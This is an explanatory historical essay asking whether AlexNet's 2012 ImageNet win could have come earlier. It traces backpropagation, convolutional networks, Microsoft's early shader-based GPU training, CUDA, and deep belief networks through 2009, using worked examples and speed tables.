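# Could AlexNet's 2012 breakthrough have happened years earlier?

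## AlexNet and the three things it needed

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 it won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, by such a wide margin that most computer vision researchers changed their methods within a year or two. Little in its basic design was new. The type of network dated from 1989, Nvidia had opened its graphics cards to general programming in 2007, and ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the contest, had been available since 2009. This raises the question of whether someone could have built AlexNet earlier and, if so, what stopped them.

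### A network small enough to follow

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Each calculation is done by a unit, which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. To classify an image, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer has one unit per category, which outputs that category's score. Training means finding weights that give the right category the highest score.

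Backpropagation computes how each weight in a network should change. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams rediscovered it and made it popular in 1986 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). In a network that reads handwritten digits, a single path might run from a pixel of brightness 1 through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, then through a weight of 0.4 to the output unit for the digit 2. If we leave out the non-linear function, the hidden unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 0.2. If the picture shows a 2, the output should be 1, so the error, measured as the squared gap, is 0.64.

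The calculation now runs backwards. The error changes at a rate of −1.6 per unit of output (twice the gap, with a minus sign because more output means less error). The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 0.5, so its rate is −1.6 × 0.5 = −0.8. The hidden unit affects the output through a weight of 0.4, so its rate is −1.6 × 0.4 = −0.64. The first weight multiplies a pixel of 1, so its rate is also −0.64. Moving each weight by a tenth of its rate, in the direction that lowers the error, changes the first weight to 0.564 and the second to 0.48, and the output rises from 0.20 to about 0.27. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied one layer at a time. One backward pass gives the rate for every weight in the network, however many there are, and training repeats the pass over all the examples many times.

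A network that connects every pixel to every unit soon has more weights than a few thousand examples can determine. LeCun, Boser and colleagues avoided this problem in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) by using a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Fukushima's Neocognitron had a similar layout in the early 1980s, but LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained its network with backpropagation.

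*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues, describes a slimmed-down version that shows how many weights sharing saves. The input is 28 by 28 pixels. A filter of 5 by 5 weights, plus one constant, slides over it and produces a map of 24 by 24 values, each measuring how strongly the filter's pattern is present at that spot. All 576 units in the map therefore share 26 weights. Four filters make four maps and need 104 weights, whereas connecting the same 2,304 units to every pixel would take about 1.8 million. The next layer averages each map down to half its width and height, so that a small shift of the pen stroke matters less. Another round of filters and averaging leads to ten output units. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. After 30 passes through 9,840 training images, which took about three days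 on a Sun workstation, it misread 3.4% of new digits.

### Why graphics cards suit the work

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. This is easy to see in a fully connected layer, where every output is a weighted sum of the same inputs. The numbers in a convolutional layer must first be rearranged, as Warden (2015) explains in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (GEMM is the standard routine for multiplying two matrices). In the digit network, each of the 576 patches becomes a column of 25 numbers, and each of the four filters becomes a row of 25. Multiplying the filter table by the patch table gives four rows of 576 numbers, which are the four maps before the constants are added.

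The copying turns 784 pixels into 14,400 entries because the patches overlap. Warden argues that it is still worthwhile, because programmers had spent decades making matrix multiplication fast and reading memory in a regular order more than makes up for the duplication. Caffe, a deep-learning library that Yangqing Jia created, works this way. Jia also measured how long each type of layer takes to run in a network of AlexNet's design. In the breakdown that Warden reproduces, the convolutional and fully connected layers took 95% of the time on a graphics card and 89% on an ordinary processor.

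Each of those 2,304 outputs is a separate sum of 25 products, and none depends on another. A graphics card, or GPU, suits such work because it was designed to compute many parts of a game's picture at the same time. The GTX 580, the card used for AlexNet, had 512 small arithmetic units. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says GPUs made this work hundreds of times faster than a normal processor could. That is probably too high, since each of the 512 units is much weaker than a processor core, and well-written processor code also does several sums at once. Programmers can increase the speedup by processing a mini-batch of pictures together. As Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain in *Deep Learning for AI*, fetching a weight from memory is slow, and a large batch lets the GPU use each weight many times per fetch.

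### The 2012 result

Contestants could make five guesses per picture, and the main score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among the five. AlexNet, which the Toronto team entered under the name SuperVision, had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had 26.2%. ImageNet's official results list the next two teams at 27.0% and 27.1%. The best three teams using hand-designed image features were therefore within a percentage point of one another and about eleven points behind AlexNet.

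Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, so it is slightly better than a single network achieved. They had first trained two of the seven on the whole of ImageNet, which then held about 15 million pictures. Five networks trained only on the contest's own pictures reached an error rate of 16.4%, and one alone reached 18.2%. The single-network result is the fairest target for an earlier AlexNet. It still beats the runner-up, ISI's entry, by eight points, and that entry also combined several classifiers.

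AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had 60,000 weights. Training AlexNet took roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures, or about 108 million picture presentations, and lasted five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too large for one card, so Krizhevsky put half on each and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. The computer was in his bedroom at his parents' house. Each card could in theory do 1.58 trillion FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second) and cost a few hundred dollars. The research group Epoch AI uses a price of about $300.

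### What might have been missing

Before 2012, the obstacle could have been a lack of affordable parallel computing, labelled data or know-how, or some mixture of these that changed over time. Each possibility would have left different evidence.

If computing was the shortage, there should be researchers who had a suitable network and enough pictures but shrank the network, or gave up, because training took too long. The same network should also improve when someone runs a larger version on a faster machine. Krizhevsky and colleagues report something close to this: the cards' memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of their network, and they expected better results simply from waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that 1990s workstations typically managed 10 million FLOP/s and that simple digit networks could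 take weeks to train. On paper, AlexNet's two cards were some 300,000 times faster than such a workstation. The shortage was of affordable computing, since much faster machines than workstations existed in the 1990s, but it is unclear whether anyone would have lent one for months to an unfashionable method.

A network trained on too little data overfits, which means it gets its training pictures right and new pictures wrong. Before ImageNet, the usual labelled collections held tens of thousands of images. Even with 1.2 million, AlexNet overfitted badly until its makers added random crops and mirror images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Their view carries weight because they might have preferred to credit their own code.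 But the ImageNet contest had already run in 2010 and 2011 on the same kind of data, and other methods had won it. A lack of pictures can help explain why nobody built AlexNet in 2005, but it explains much less about why nobody built it in 2010.

Know-how is harder to pin down. It includes the design of the network, working software, and the many small settings that decide whether training succeeds. The clearest evidence that a lack of know-how was the obstacle would be a team that failed, then succeeded with the same machines and pictures after changing its method. LeCun adds that in the 1990s researchers had to write their software tools from scratch, and many institutions were reluctant to release theirs. Confidence also belongs here, though imperfectly, because a student who expects reviewers to dismiss neural networks has less reason to spend a year on the attempt. According to the prologue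 of the 2017 reprint, a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

The people closest to the work mostly credit data and hardware. Bengio and two colleagues attribute the victory to the labelled images and to Krizhevsky's "very efficient use of multiple GPUs", and describe the network as basically the kind LeCun had been developing for years. All three had championed neural networks through the decades when few others did, so it suits them to say that the idea was right all along and lacked only data and hardware. That may still be true, but using GPUs very efficiently also takes skill. LeCun writes that researchers at Microsoft, Stanford, the Swiss institute IDSIA and elsewhere had run convolutional networks on GPUs before Krizhevsky,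 whose code stood out for its efficiency on very large and deep networks.

The constraints were also linked, since more data was useful only with more computing power, as a small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy illustrates. In 2022 he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 zip-code network, using shrunken digits from a later collection because the original images were lost. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. Modern training methods cut the errors to 32 with no extra images, but took nearly four times as much training. The old methods with about seven times as many images cut them to 54. But that run processed about 5 million digits during training, compared with 168,000 for the first copy, so three days of training on the 1989 workstation would have become roughly three months. Digits are far easier to recognize than photographs, so the gains on ImageNet might not be the same size.

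### Two meanings of "could"

Whether AlexNet could have come earlier can mean two things. The first is whether someone who already knew its method could have carried it out in, say, 2008, with the computers and images then obtainable. The second is how likely researchers were to build it earlier, when they still had to find the method and had no proof that one existed.

Epoch AI has worked out an extreme case of the first kind. It calculated that 16 million GTX 580 cards, at a cost of around $5 billion, could have trained a model as large as GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, in three months. Some inputs are guesses, and the calculation covers only hardware. Even if it is exactly right, it is little evidence that GPT-4 was close in 2012, because the transformer, the network design behind such models, did not appear until 2017.

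For AlexNet, the gap between the two answers comes largely from the time needed to find the right settings. One training run took five to six days with the settings already chosen. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network before it beat its competitors, and he started with GPU code he had already written for a smaller set of images. At six days a run, a pair of GPUs allows about 60 full runs in a year. On hardware ten times slower, each run takes two months, which allows only six. Someone who already knew the right settings could accept that delay because they would need only one run, but someone still looking for them would probably have run out of time or money, or concluded from a few poor results that the approach did not work.

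With hindsight, people would have changed the data they collected as well as the computations they ran. Anyone who knew in 2005 what a million labelled photographs would make possible would have had good reason to pay for the labelling. Without that knowledge, the expense was hard to justify. When Fei-Fei Li was assembling ImageNet in 2007, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far".

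## The first neural networks on graphics cards, 2004–2006

Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung, at Soongsil University in Seoul, were among the first to run a neural network on a graphics card. They wanted to find text in pictures and video frames faster. Their network had 30 units in each hidden layer and used a window of 11 by 11 pixels to classify each position in a picture as text or not text. Because the calculation is the same at every position, they collected many windows into one matrix, put the weights into another, and multiplied the two on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. In *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004), they report a 20-fold speedup over a CPU alone.

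Oh and Jung do not name the processor or describe the program it ran, so their comparison may overstate the card's advantage. The processor took 11.743 units of time (presumably seconds) and the card took 0.53. The card spent almost nine-tenths of its time (0.469) creating textures, the picture-like arrays in which it keeps its data, and only 0.061 on the arithmetic. Oh and Jung only ran a network that they had already trained, and they left learning methods suited to GPUs for later research.

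### Training a network by drawing triangles

Microsoft had a reason to try training on graphics cards, because its handwriting recognisers took weeks to train, more than three in the worst cases, and it needed one for each language. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

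Graphics cards at the time could only do calculations as part of drawing an image. A game describes its scene as triangles, and the card calculates the colour of each pixel in a triangle by running a short program called a pixel shader. A shader can add and multiply, and a colour is four numbers, usually for red, green, blue and opacity. Steinkraus and colleagues stored the neural network's numbers where the colours would normally go.

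To add two lists of numbers, the programmer stores both as textures, the pictures that games wrap around surfaces, and instructs the card to draw a triangle. Lists and matrices are rectangular, so the programmer also sets a rectangular viewport, and the card computes only the pixels inside both the triangle and the viewport. At each of those pixels, the shader fetches the matching entries from the two textures, adds them and writes the sum as the pixel's colour. The finished picture contains the sums and can serve as a texture for the next drawing. Backpropagation also needs the weight matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the shader swaps the two coordinates before fetching each value.

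Weighted sums, which make up most of a neural network's computation, were harder. Because the card computed many pixels at once and in any order, a shader could not keep a running total from one pixel to the next. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore split each sum across several rendering passes.

A digit's 784 pixels fill 196 colours of four numbers each. In the first drawing, the shader multiplies each group of four pixels by its four weights and adds the products, which leaves 196 partial sums for each hidden unit. Further drawings add neighbouring partial sums. If each drawing combines four at a time, the 196 become 49, then 13, then 4, then 1. The card needs five drawings for a sum that an ordinary processor completes in one loop, although the card works on all the hidden units in parallel. The full forward and backward pass for each digit used about twenty different shaders, some of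 them several times.

Another limit was the connection between the card and the rest of the computer, which could carry data to the card at 1 gigabyte per second but was much slower in the other direction. Copying the weights back after every digit would have used up the time that the card saved. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore loaded the weights onto the card at the start and copied them back only occasionally to check progress. They sent the digits over in groups of 1,000 because each transfer took time to set up. Meanwhile, the computer's main processor shifted and rotated digits to make extra training examples, a technique similar to the cropping and mirroring that AlexNet's makers later used.

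The card also had to do enough arithmetic on each number it received to keep the connection from being the bottleneck. Each pixel value required about three multiplications and additions per hidden unit, and the researchers found that a network needed at least 300 hidden units to reach that point.

### Why they chose gaming cards and neural networks

Engineers had been building special chips for neural networks since around 1990. Schmidhuber lists seven such efforts from that decade in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Steinkraus and colleagues thought dedicated hardware was usually expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and out of date within a few years. People without the machine also could not use the results. One of the three researchers had seen or taken part in several failed projects of this kind.

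A high-end gaming card cost $200 to $500, and millions of players paid for its development. New cards ran code written for old ones, and the latest generation had doubled the speed of the researchers' program. Of these advantages, the speedup from new cards mattered most over the following years, because a team that wrote code for gaming cards would get faster hardware without designing any.

They also considered which learning methods would suit a graphics card. They ruled out support vector machines (a leading rival to neural networks), decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and several others because these methods read memory too often for the amount of arithmetic they do. A support vector machine classifies a new example by comparing it with stored training examples, whereas a neural network uses a fixed set of weights that can stay on the card. Researchers who wanted to use graphics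 cards therefore had a practical reason to choose neural networks, whatever they thought of the networks' accuracy.

### A small gain over good processor code

Steinkraus and colleagues compared the cards with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 running either their own basic program or Intel's Math Kernel Library, a collection of carefully tuned routines. The table gives training speeds, with the last three columns shown as multiples of the basic program's speed.

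| Hidden units | Basic program, digits per second | Intel library | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | ATI Radeon X800 (accuracy too low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

The Nvidia card ran 3.3 times as fast as a basic program on the computer's existing processor. Intel's library gave a 2.2-fold speedup on that same processor, so the card was only 1.5 times as fast as the best processor code. With 1,000 hidden units, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training digits would take about 11 minutes with the basic program, 5 with Intel's library and 3.5 with the card. The card was slower than the library on the smallest network, but its advantage grew with the size of the network, which was the most encouraging result for anyone who wanted to train a much larger one.

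The ATI card was faster still, but it stored numbers in 24 bits, with 16 of them for the digits, while the Nvidia card used 32 bits. Training changes weights by tiny amounts that add up over many examples. Near 0.5, the numbers that a 24-bit card can represent are roughly 0.00001 apart. If each example should raise a weight of 0.5 by 0.000001, the card rounds the result back to 0.5 each time, so the weight is unchanged even after a thousand examples. With 32 bits, the gaps are more than a hundred times smaller, so the changes accumulate. The network trained on the ATI card made about twice as many errors as the one trained on the processor. However, 24 bits were enough to run a finished network, and the ATI card did this up to 3.4 times as fast as the basic program, compared with 1.1 times for Intel's library.

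Steinkraus and colleagues did not use all of the Nvidia card's power. They write that their speeds were well below what the manufacturers advertised, and that neither company had published how its card's fast memory worked, which they needed to know to tune the code. They also updated the weights after every digit, which they preferred for handwriting, so they did not get the speedup from mini-batches. The 1.5-fold gain therefore comes from one program on one card, and better code might have raised it considerably.

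### From handwriting to CUDA

Ian Buck, the second of the three authors, was a doctoral student at Stanford when he worked on this problem. His résumé lists an internship at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2003, on running handwriting and speech recognition on GPUs. By the time the paper came out, he was at Nvidia. He recalls in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that he joined the company in 2005 to start CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its cards in a C-like language, and that at first only he and one other engineer worked on it. Nvidia's biography of him, printed with *AI Innovators Adopt NVIDIA Vera*, calls him the inventor of CUDA but gives 2004 as the year he joined.

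At Stanford, Buck had worked on Brook, a language that hid the GPU's triangles and textures from the programmer, because moving a program to a GPU took, in his words, "a PhD in computer graphics". He had computer vision and AI in mind as uses, but also scientific computing, data mining and graphics itself, and he does not describe Nvidia's CUDA as built for neural networks.

Researchers in 2005 had poor tools for programming GPUs, but not all of them had to write shaders by hand. Buck and his colleagues had published Brook in August 2004, and it translated C-like code for both Nvidia and ATI cards. It still restricted how a program could read and write memory, a limit that Buck says CUDA relaxed. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) gives a common account of these years in its appendix, which says that until 2007 the only way to program a GPU was to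 translate the method into graphical operations, which was "hard to code and difficult to debug". That was true of what the cards accepted, but Brook could do the translation for the programmer.

### Turning a convolution into a matrix product

Steinkraus and colleagues ended by saying that they were working on a convolutional network. On 31 August 2005, Siddhartha Puri, also at Microsoft, applied for a patent on one. *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2007) describes the same basic method: draw a single triangle over the whole viewport, store the data in textures, and spread the sums over several drawings.

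Puri put much of his effort into avoiding the card's weaknesses. Each drawing had a fixed overhead on top of its arithmetic, so he used algebra to combine the formulas for several steps of the network, which existing processor programs ran as separate functions. Conditional instructions were also slow. Programs normally need one to check whether a filter has run off the edge of the picture, but Puri avoided it by setting the card to return zero for any pixel outside the texture. A researcher who wanted to train on a 2005 card had to find these techniques or accept a slower program, though none of them improves a network's accuracy.

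Another idea from Microsoft had more lasting influence and did not need a graphics card. Programmers usually wrote a convolutional layer as short nested loops, but processors handle short loops badly. *Unfolded convolution for fast feature extraction* (Simard, Steinkraus and Chellapilla, 2007), a patent application filed in October 2005, avoids these loops by turning the whole layer into one matrix multiplication, using the rearrangement shown earlier for the 1989 digit network.

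The first layer of that network had only one input picture. The rearrangement helps more in deeper layers, which take in several maps. The example in the patent application is a layer with three 3-by-3 input maps, 2-by-2 filters and two output maps. Each output map has its own filter for each input map and adds up the three results, so the layer has six filters. A 2-by-2 filter fits into a 3-by-3 map in four positions, so each output map has four values.

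For example, if the first input map has the rows 1 0 2, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1, its top-left patch is 1 0 over 0 1, which we write in one line as 1 0 0 1. The table lists the patches in this form for every position and every input map. Its last two rows contain the filters.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 2 0 0 1 | 4 | 4 |
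| Top right | 0 2 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom left | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Filters for A | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 | | |
| Filters for B | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 | | |

The top-left value of output A is the sum of the twelve numbers in the first row, each multiplied by the matching filter weight for A. Input 1 contributes 2, input 2 contributes 1 and input 3 contributes 1, for a total of 4. Multiplying a table of 4 rows and 12 columns by a table of 12 rows and 2 columns gives all eight output values.

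The conventional program's innermost loop runs for two steps, the width of the filter, before it must jump to another row. After the rearrangement, the loop runs for twelve steps, and the processor reads its numbers in order. The rearrangement requires copying, which turns 27 input values into 48. But the program copies them only once, however many output maps there are, so with 50 output maps the extra work is negligible.

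Training uses the same tables. The program multiplies the input table, with its rows and columns swapped, by the output errors to find how much to change each weight. It multiplies the output errors by the filter table, swapped the same way, to find the errors to pass back to the previous layer. Because the program had copied some inputs several times, it then adds up the errors from each input's copies. Simard and colleagues report that training on an ordinary processor became at least three times faster.

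*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) compared two ways of speeding up convolutional networks. Rearranging the convolution and using tuned matrix routines on the processor made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster, while a shader program on a graphics card made them 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. The card's figures are 1.3 to 1.4 times the processor's, so the card was probably about a third faster than good processor code. The highest and lowest figures in each range may come from different networks, but even dividing the card's highest figure, 4.1, by the processor's lowest, 2.4, gives only 1.7.

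Most of the improvement therefore came from better software. Rearranging the convolution brought no speedup without the tuned routines, according to OpenGenus's summary of the paper. The rearrangement stayed in use longer than the shader code. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) credits it to Chellapilla and colleagues and calls it a popular way to implement convolution. Caffe also used it, according to Warden.

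### What was missing in 2006

By 2006 a few people at Microsoft could train a convolutional network on a gaming card, and they knew how to make convolution efficient. So early forms of AlexNet's basic network and hardware already existed. But the networks were tiny. AlexNet had more than 450 times as many weights as the example in Simard and colleagues' patent application. In that example, the last convolutional layer produces 50 maps of 5 by 5 values. These 1,250 values feed 100 hidden units, which takes 125,000 weights, and the other layers add only a few thousand.

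Computing power was an obstacle to anything on AlexNet's scale. The network with 1,000 hidden units that Steinkraus and colleagues trained had about 794,000 weights, each requiring roughly six FLOP per digit. The Nvidia card processed about 290 digits per second, which works out to 1.4 billion FLOP/s. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken years. Memory was also tight. The largest texture they could count on held 2,048 by 2,048 colours, or 16.8 million numbers, so AlexNet's weights alone would have needed four textures.

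The Microsoft researchers wanted to train their existing recognisers faster, so that they could try out ideas sooner and bring products to market earlier. They do not report having to give up a larger network because the card was too slow. Their test problems also gave them little reason to use larger networks. OpenGenus gives error rates below 1.2% for the networks in the 2006 paper, so even a perfect network would have gained only about one percentage point. Classifying photographs into many categories would have left far more room for improvement, but nobody had labelled nearly as many photographs as ImageNet contains. Even for single characters, Simard and colleagues called collecting labelled data "a tedious and expensive task".

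A determined group could have gone further by training in mini-batches, using networks with thousands of hidden units, where the card's advantage was growing, and buying each new generation of cards. Several times the speed of good processor code seems plausible, because the ATI card had already reached three times the speed of Intel's library, and Steinkraus and colleagues expected its successor to have 32-bit arithmetic. That might have produced a much larger network for handwriting or for small pictures of objects. It would not have produced AlexNet, because there were too few pictures to train on and the cards were still too slow.

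Without hindsight, researchers had less reason to try. In 2006, a program written with shaders was measured at about a third faster than one that called a standard matrix library. Researchers had to learn to write shaders, though, and the library worked on every computer in the office. The better argument for graphics cards, made by Steinkraus and colleagues, was that GPUs were improving faster than processors, so the gap would widen with every generation. They were right, but a research group could reasonably wait for the gap to widen, and groups that waited until 2007 could use CUDA instead of shaders.

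## Programmable graphics cards and large unsupervised networks, 2007–2009

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 for a generation of cards it had introduced in November 2006. Programmers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. They wrote a C program that ran on the computer's main processor and, for the computationally heavy steps, launched a function called a kernel, which the card ran thousands of times in parallel.

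Each run of the kernel is a thread, and the programmer groups threads into blocks of up to 512. To add two lists of 1,000 numbers, a programmer writes a kernel that adds one pair, then runs it in four blocks of 256 threads. Each thread works out which pair to add from its block number and its place in the block. With blocks, threads and pairs all numbered from zero, thread 5 of block 2 adds pair 2 × 256 + 5 = 517. The last 24 threads have no pair to add. In 2005 the same job required two textures, a viewport, a triangle and a shader.

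Threads in the same block can also exchange numbers, unlike the pixels of a drawing. Every thread can read and write the card's large global memory, but a single read may take hundreds of clock cycles. Each block has a small, fast shared memory, which on 2008 cards held 16 kilobytes, or about 4,000 numbers. A good program copies numbers from global to shared memory once and then uses them many times.

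This made sums easier. Adding up the 784 products for one hidden unit of a digit network took five drawings on a 2005 card. In CUDA, a block of 512 threads can do it in one launch. Each thread takes one or two of the products and writes their total to shared memory. The threads then add these totals in pairs, halving the number each round, until one remains after nine rounds. Between rounds, a barrier makes each thread wait until the others have finished writing.

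*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, which Ian Buck and three colleagues at Nvidia wrote for ACM Queue in 2008, reports that students at the University of Virginia could write a correct data-clustering program after three lectures. Nvidia had an interest in making CUDA sound easy, and a correct program was not always fast. Uetz and Behnke (2009) warn in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks* that CUDA code needed far more manual tuning than CPU code. Its speed depended heavily on the order in which threads read memory, because the card can combine requests only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers.

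Nvidia also supplied a tuned matrix library, CUBLAS, so researchers with fully connected networks could avoid most of this work. In principle, researchers could also have used CUBLAS for convolutional networks by rearranging the convolutions into matrix multiplications, a method that Chellapilla, Puri and Simard at Microsoft had published in 2006.

### Why researchers were training without labels

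By the time CUDA appeared, some of the leading neural network researchers had turned away from training on labelled examples alone. Backpropagation often worked badly in networks with more than about three hidden layers if the weights started at random values. Training was slow and tended to end at a poor solution, partly because the gradients become very small in the lower layers.

Labels were also scarce, and *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) argued that each label gives a network very little information. Naming one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, so the 60,000 labels in MNIST supply about 200,000 bits, while the paper's network had 1.7 million weights. A picture contains much more information than its label, so a network that learns to produce pictures has more to learn from, and unlabelled pictures are plentiful.

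Their network, a deep belief network, is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold the picture, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer don't connect to each other. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, converts the total into a probability, and switches on with that probability. The same weights also work in reverse, from the hidden units to the visible ones.

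Training uses a rule called contrastive divergence:

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + η (⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩ data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩ sample)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, xᵢ and hⱼ are their states (1 for on, 0 for off), and η is a small number that sets the step size. The angle brackets stand for an average over a group of examples. To get the "data" average, the program sets the visible units to a real picture, switches the hidden units on or off, and records whether units i and j are both on. It then lets the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the picture, updates the hidden units again from that reconstruction, and records the "sample" average.

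If a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for 40 of 100 real digits but only 25 of the 100 reconstructions, the difference is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and with η at 0.1 the weight between them rises by 0.015. The rule uses no labels. It strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often for real digits than for reconstructions, and weakens it if they are on together less often.

After training one layer, the program freezes its weights and uses the hidden units' activity as data for the next. Hinton and colleagues built three hidden layers this way, adding the digit labels as extra inputs when they trained the top one. Each layer took a few hours to train on a 3 GHz processor, and the network then misclassified 2.49% of the test digits. A slower procedure that adjusted all the layers together reduced the error to 1.25%, and training took about a week in all.

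The best ordinary networks trained with backpropagation had an error of about 1.5% on the same version of the task, in which the learning method isn't told which pixels are neighbours. Methods without that restriction had already done much better. Hinton and colleagues list a convolutional network with an error of 0.4%, which Simard, Steinkraus and Platt had trained in 2003 with backpropagation, labels and distorted copies of the digits. Hinton's group had not tried distorted copies, partly because its fine-tuning procedure was too slow. In 2006 the new method was therefore the best way to train a network without information about how the pixels were arranged, but a supervised convolutional network, the type that AlexNet would be, made a third as many errors.

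Most followers used a simpler version. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) recalls that from 2006 to 2011 his laboratory and those of Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun trained stacks of these machines without labels, then added an output layer and finished with backpropagation. He says that with this unsupervised pre-training, a network learns faster than from random weights and does better on new examples because it has done most of its learning without labels.

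### Stanford's 100-million-weight target

If unlabelled pictures were plentiful, the obvious next step was to train a bigger network on more of them. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) argued that few people had done this because training was too slow. They wanted to train networks with 100 million weights, while the four earlier deep belief networks whose size they could establish had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

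Each small update to the weights depends on the one before, so spreading the examples over many computers would not have helped much. The work inside a single update had to run in parallel, and graphics cards are good at that. The researchers used an Nvidia GTX 280, which had 240 small arithmetic units and 1 gigabyte of memory.

Moving data was still the main bottleneck, as it had been for Steinkraus and colleagues in 2005. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent calculating, and the rest went to moving data to and from the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training, sent the pictures over in large chunks, and processed them in mini-batches of 192. Within a batch, each block of threads could handle one picture, with each thread computing one unit.

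They timed a single restricted Boltzmann machine at four sizes. The table shows how long one million training examples took on the card and on a two-core 3.16 GHz processor running a highly tuned matrix library.

| Visible × hidden units | Weights (millions) | Processor | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
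| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedups to the card's efficiency on large matrices. Judging from their timings, this explains the smaller part of the increase. Between the second row and the last, the number of weights grew 10.8-fold. The card's time grew 9.4-fold, so it became slightly more efficient, but the processor's time grew 42-fold. If the processor's time per weight had stayed the same, the card would have been about 19 times as fast as the processor on the largest network. The processor may have run short of fast memory, or the program may have handled large matrices badly. A researcher with that computer would have waited 35 hours whatever the cause, but the 72.6-fold speedup is a poor guide to how much faster graphics cards had become in general.

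The speedup was about tenfold for a second type of network, in which each hidden unit takes input from only one patch of the picture. In one test, patches of 24 by 24 pixels, with centers 8 pixels apart, covered a picture of 144 by 144 pixels. Each of the 256 patches had 192 hidden units and its own weights, for a total of 28 million weights. The card was less efficient with this type of network because it had to multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones. Even so, Raina and colleagues could train one with four hidden layers and 96 million weights. They gave the training time for a network of about that size as around a day, compared with several weeks on the processor.

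That test network would need only about 110,000 weights if all 256 patches shared the same ones. Raina and colleagues point out that sharing weights this way, with patches one pixel apart, makes the network convolutional. They had also written a convolution routine for the card, which applied 32 filters to 32 images more than 100 times as fast as a plain C program did.

Raina and colleagues at Stanford thus had a fast convolution routine in 2009 and could train more weights on one card than AlexNet would have. But they reported only running times, and did not test whether their large networks could recognise anything or whether 100 million weights were better than 2 million. They argued for size largely by analogy with language processing, where simple models trained on far more text had beaten complicated ones.

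### Supervised networks in Bonn

Sven Behnke's group at the University of Bonn used CUDA for networks that learned from labeled data. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) describes a convolutional network running on a GTX 285, a slightly faster relative of the card used at Stanford.

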